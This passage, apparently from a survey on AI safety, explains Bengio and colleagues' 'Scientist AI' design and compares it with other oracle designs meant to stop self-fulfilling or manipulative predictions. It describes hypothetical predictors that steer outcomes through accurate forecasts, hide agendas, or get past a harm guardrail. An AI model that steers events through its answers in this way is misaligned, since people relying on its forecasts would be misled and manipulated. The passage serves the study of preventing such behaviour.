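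Later evidence makes it look harder to keep a model unaware of itself. G. and Lindsey found that fine-tuning models on an assistant's replies was enough to make them treat their own text differently from other text. Even a model that is unaware of itself may make self-fulfilling predictions. John Maxwell argued that such a model could reach one just by believing that some predictor is always right.

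### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a more detailed design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" learns a probability distribution over theories that could explain its data and answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Each question should then have exactly one correct answer, which Bayes's rule determines from the data and the theories' initial probabilities.

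The 2025 paper treats this uniqueness as a safeguard, because a system with several equally correct answers could choose among them to influence events. The safeguard fails if a question is conditional on an event to which the system assigns zero probability. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective.

As further protection, the paper's system keeps no memory between questions, and users can ask it to assume that nobody will read its answer. A second copy of the system can check whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer. The paper also argues that theories containing a hidden agenda should be rare because they take longer to describe, and ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before any evidence is considered.

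Bengio and colleagues developed the design further in 2026, in work involving the AI safety organisation LawZero. They separate claims from facts in the training data. If someone writes on a web page that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that they wrote it, and the predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from adopting goals described in the training data. It would treat a story about an AI that seizes power as evidence about what people write, whereas an ordinary language model might learn to continue the story.

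Their rule for "consequence-invariant" training is that the effects of published answers must not influence training. The rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of a predictor, because comparing their errors after release would favor versions whose answers influence outcomes, as population-based training did. Observations made after release can be used to train a later model, but only as ordinary data.

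A random walk illustrates what indifference would mean. A marker moves one step left or right at a time, and if a predictor publishes a probability between 25 and 75 percent for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could push the marker towards position 10 with accurate forecasts, by publishing 75 percent whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25 percent whenever it is to the right.

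Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat futures alike if nothing in its initial assumptions distinguishes them. If left and right are interchangeable, its forecast for a step right from position 5 must equal its forecast for a step left from −5. This rules out steering the marker towards 10, which would require pushing it right from both positions. The predictor could still steer it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

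For self-fulfilling predictions, the design separates estimating from choosing. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published a given forecast q. A separate program, called the scaffold, looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(event, if the system publishes q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If none qualifies, it can publish the forecast that comes closest.

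A guardrail also withholds any answer that would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with saying nothing. Suppose the harm is a bank run, which has a 50 percent chance if the system stays silent, and that publishing 10, 60 or 90 percent would make that the actual chance. Publishing 60 percent would raise the log-odds by about 0.4, and publishing 90 percent would raise them by about 2.2. Publishing 10 percent would lower them by about 2.2, so the system would publish 10 percent. This is a good result for the bank, but somebody had to specify that a run was the harm to avoid. The calculation also assumes that silence is the cautious option, which is false if people need a warning that a dam may fail.

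Heitzig suggests using the smallest self-consistent range instead of the scaffold's harm-based choice. This would avoid having to define harm, but the forecast would be less definite.

The main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share at any level of loss. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

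Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues illustrate why R might be tiny by imagining a chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 important exchanges each. The predictor acting as its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One learned habit, such as trusting a certain style of message, could cause thousands of mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly push a model towards harmful habits, and that a harmful pattern would still be a rare coincidence. This is plausible for elaborate plots but less convincing for a harm that follows from one simple error. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among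 trained networks, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small.

The proposal is also not yet a working system. It specifies what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a complete algorithm. The accuracy results hold only if training approaches the ideal Bayesian answer, and the safety results cover only one predictor at a time. The design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so its guarantees don't apply to a pretrained model that developers adapt afterwards. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

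### What each design gives up

The differences are clearest in the newspaper's bank-run forecast, where the chance of a run is again 50 percent if the newspaper prints nothing. A counterfactual oracle would answer 50 percent.

| Design | Answer about the bank run | Main cost or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | "Yes" or "no" | Little information, and either answer may fulfil itself |
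| Competing predictors | A forecast for each action the central bank might take | Needs a decision-maker and equally informed predictors |
| Smallest self-consistent range | 10% to 50% | Less precision, and needs good estimates of readers' reactions |
| Self-unaware predictor | Depends on how it models other forecasters | Nobody knows how to train one reliably |
| Scientist AI | 10%, if the scaffold minimises predicted harm | Needs a definition of harm and untested assumptions about training |

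The low-bandwidth oracle and the range both provide less information, but the range is the better tradeoff for self-fulfilling predictions. It becomes wide only when publishing the prediction would affect the outcome, whereas a short list of answers is just as uninformative about Halley's comet, which no prediction can affect. The short list is more useful against a different danger, an oracle that might send a harmful message.

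Competing predictors and Scientist AI can give precise forecasts of what will happen after people read them, but they require more from developers. Hudson's method changes only the training objective, so developers could test it on existing language models wherever a user chooses among a few well-defined actions. Scientist AI covers many more questions, but developers would have to train a new kind of predictor from scratch.

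A range or a harm-based choice of forecast would be easier to add to an existing model because an outside program can query the model about how people would react to each forecast. But if the model skews its estimates of readers' reactions, the program will publish whichever forecast those estimates lead to, even though it follows its rule correctly.
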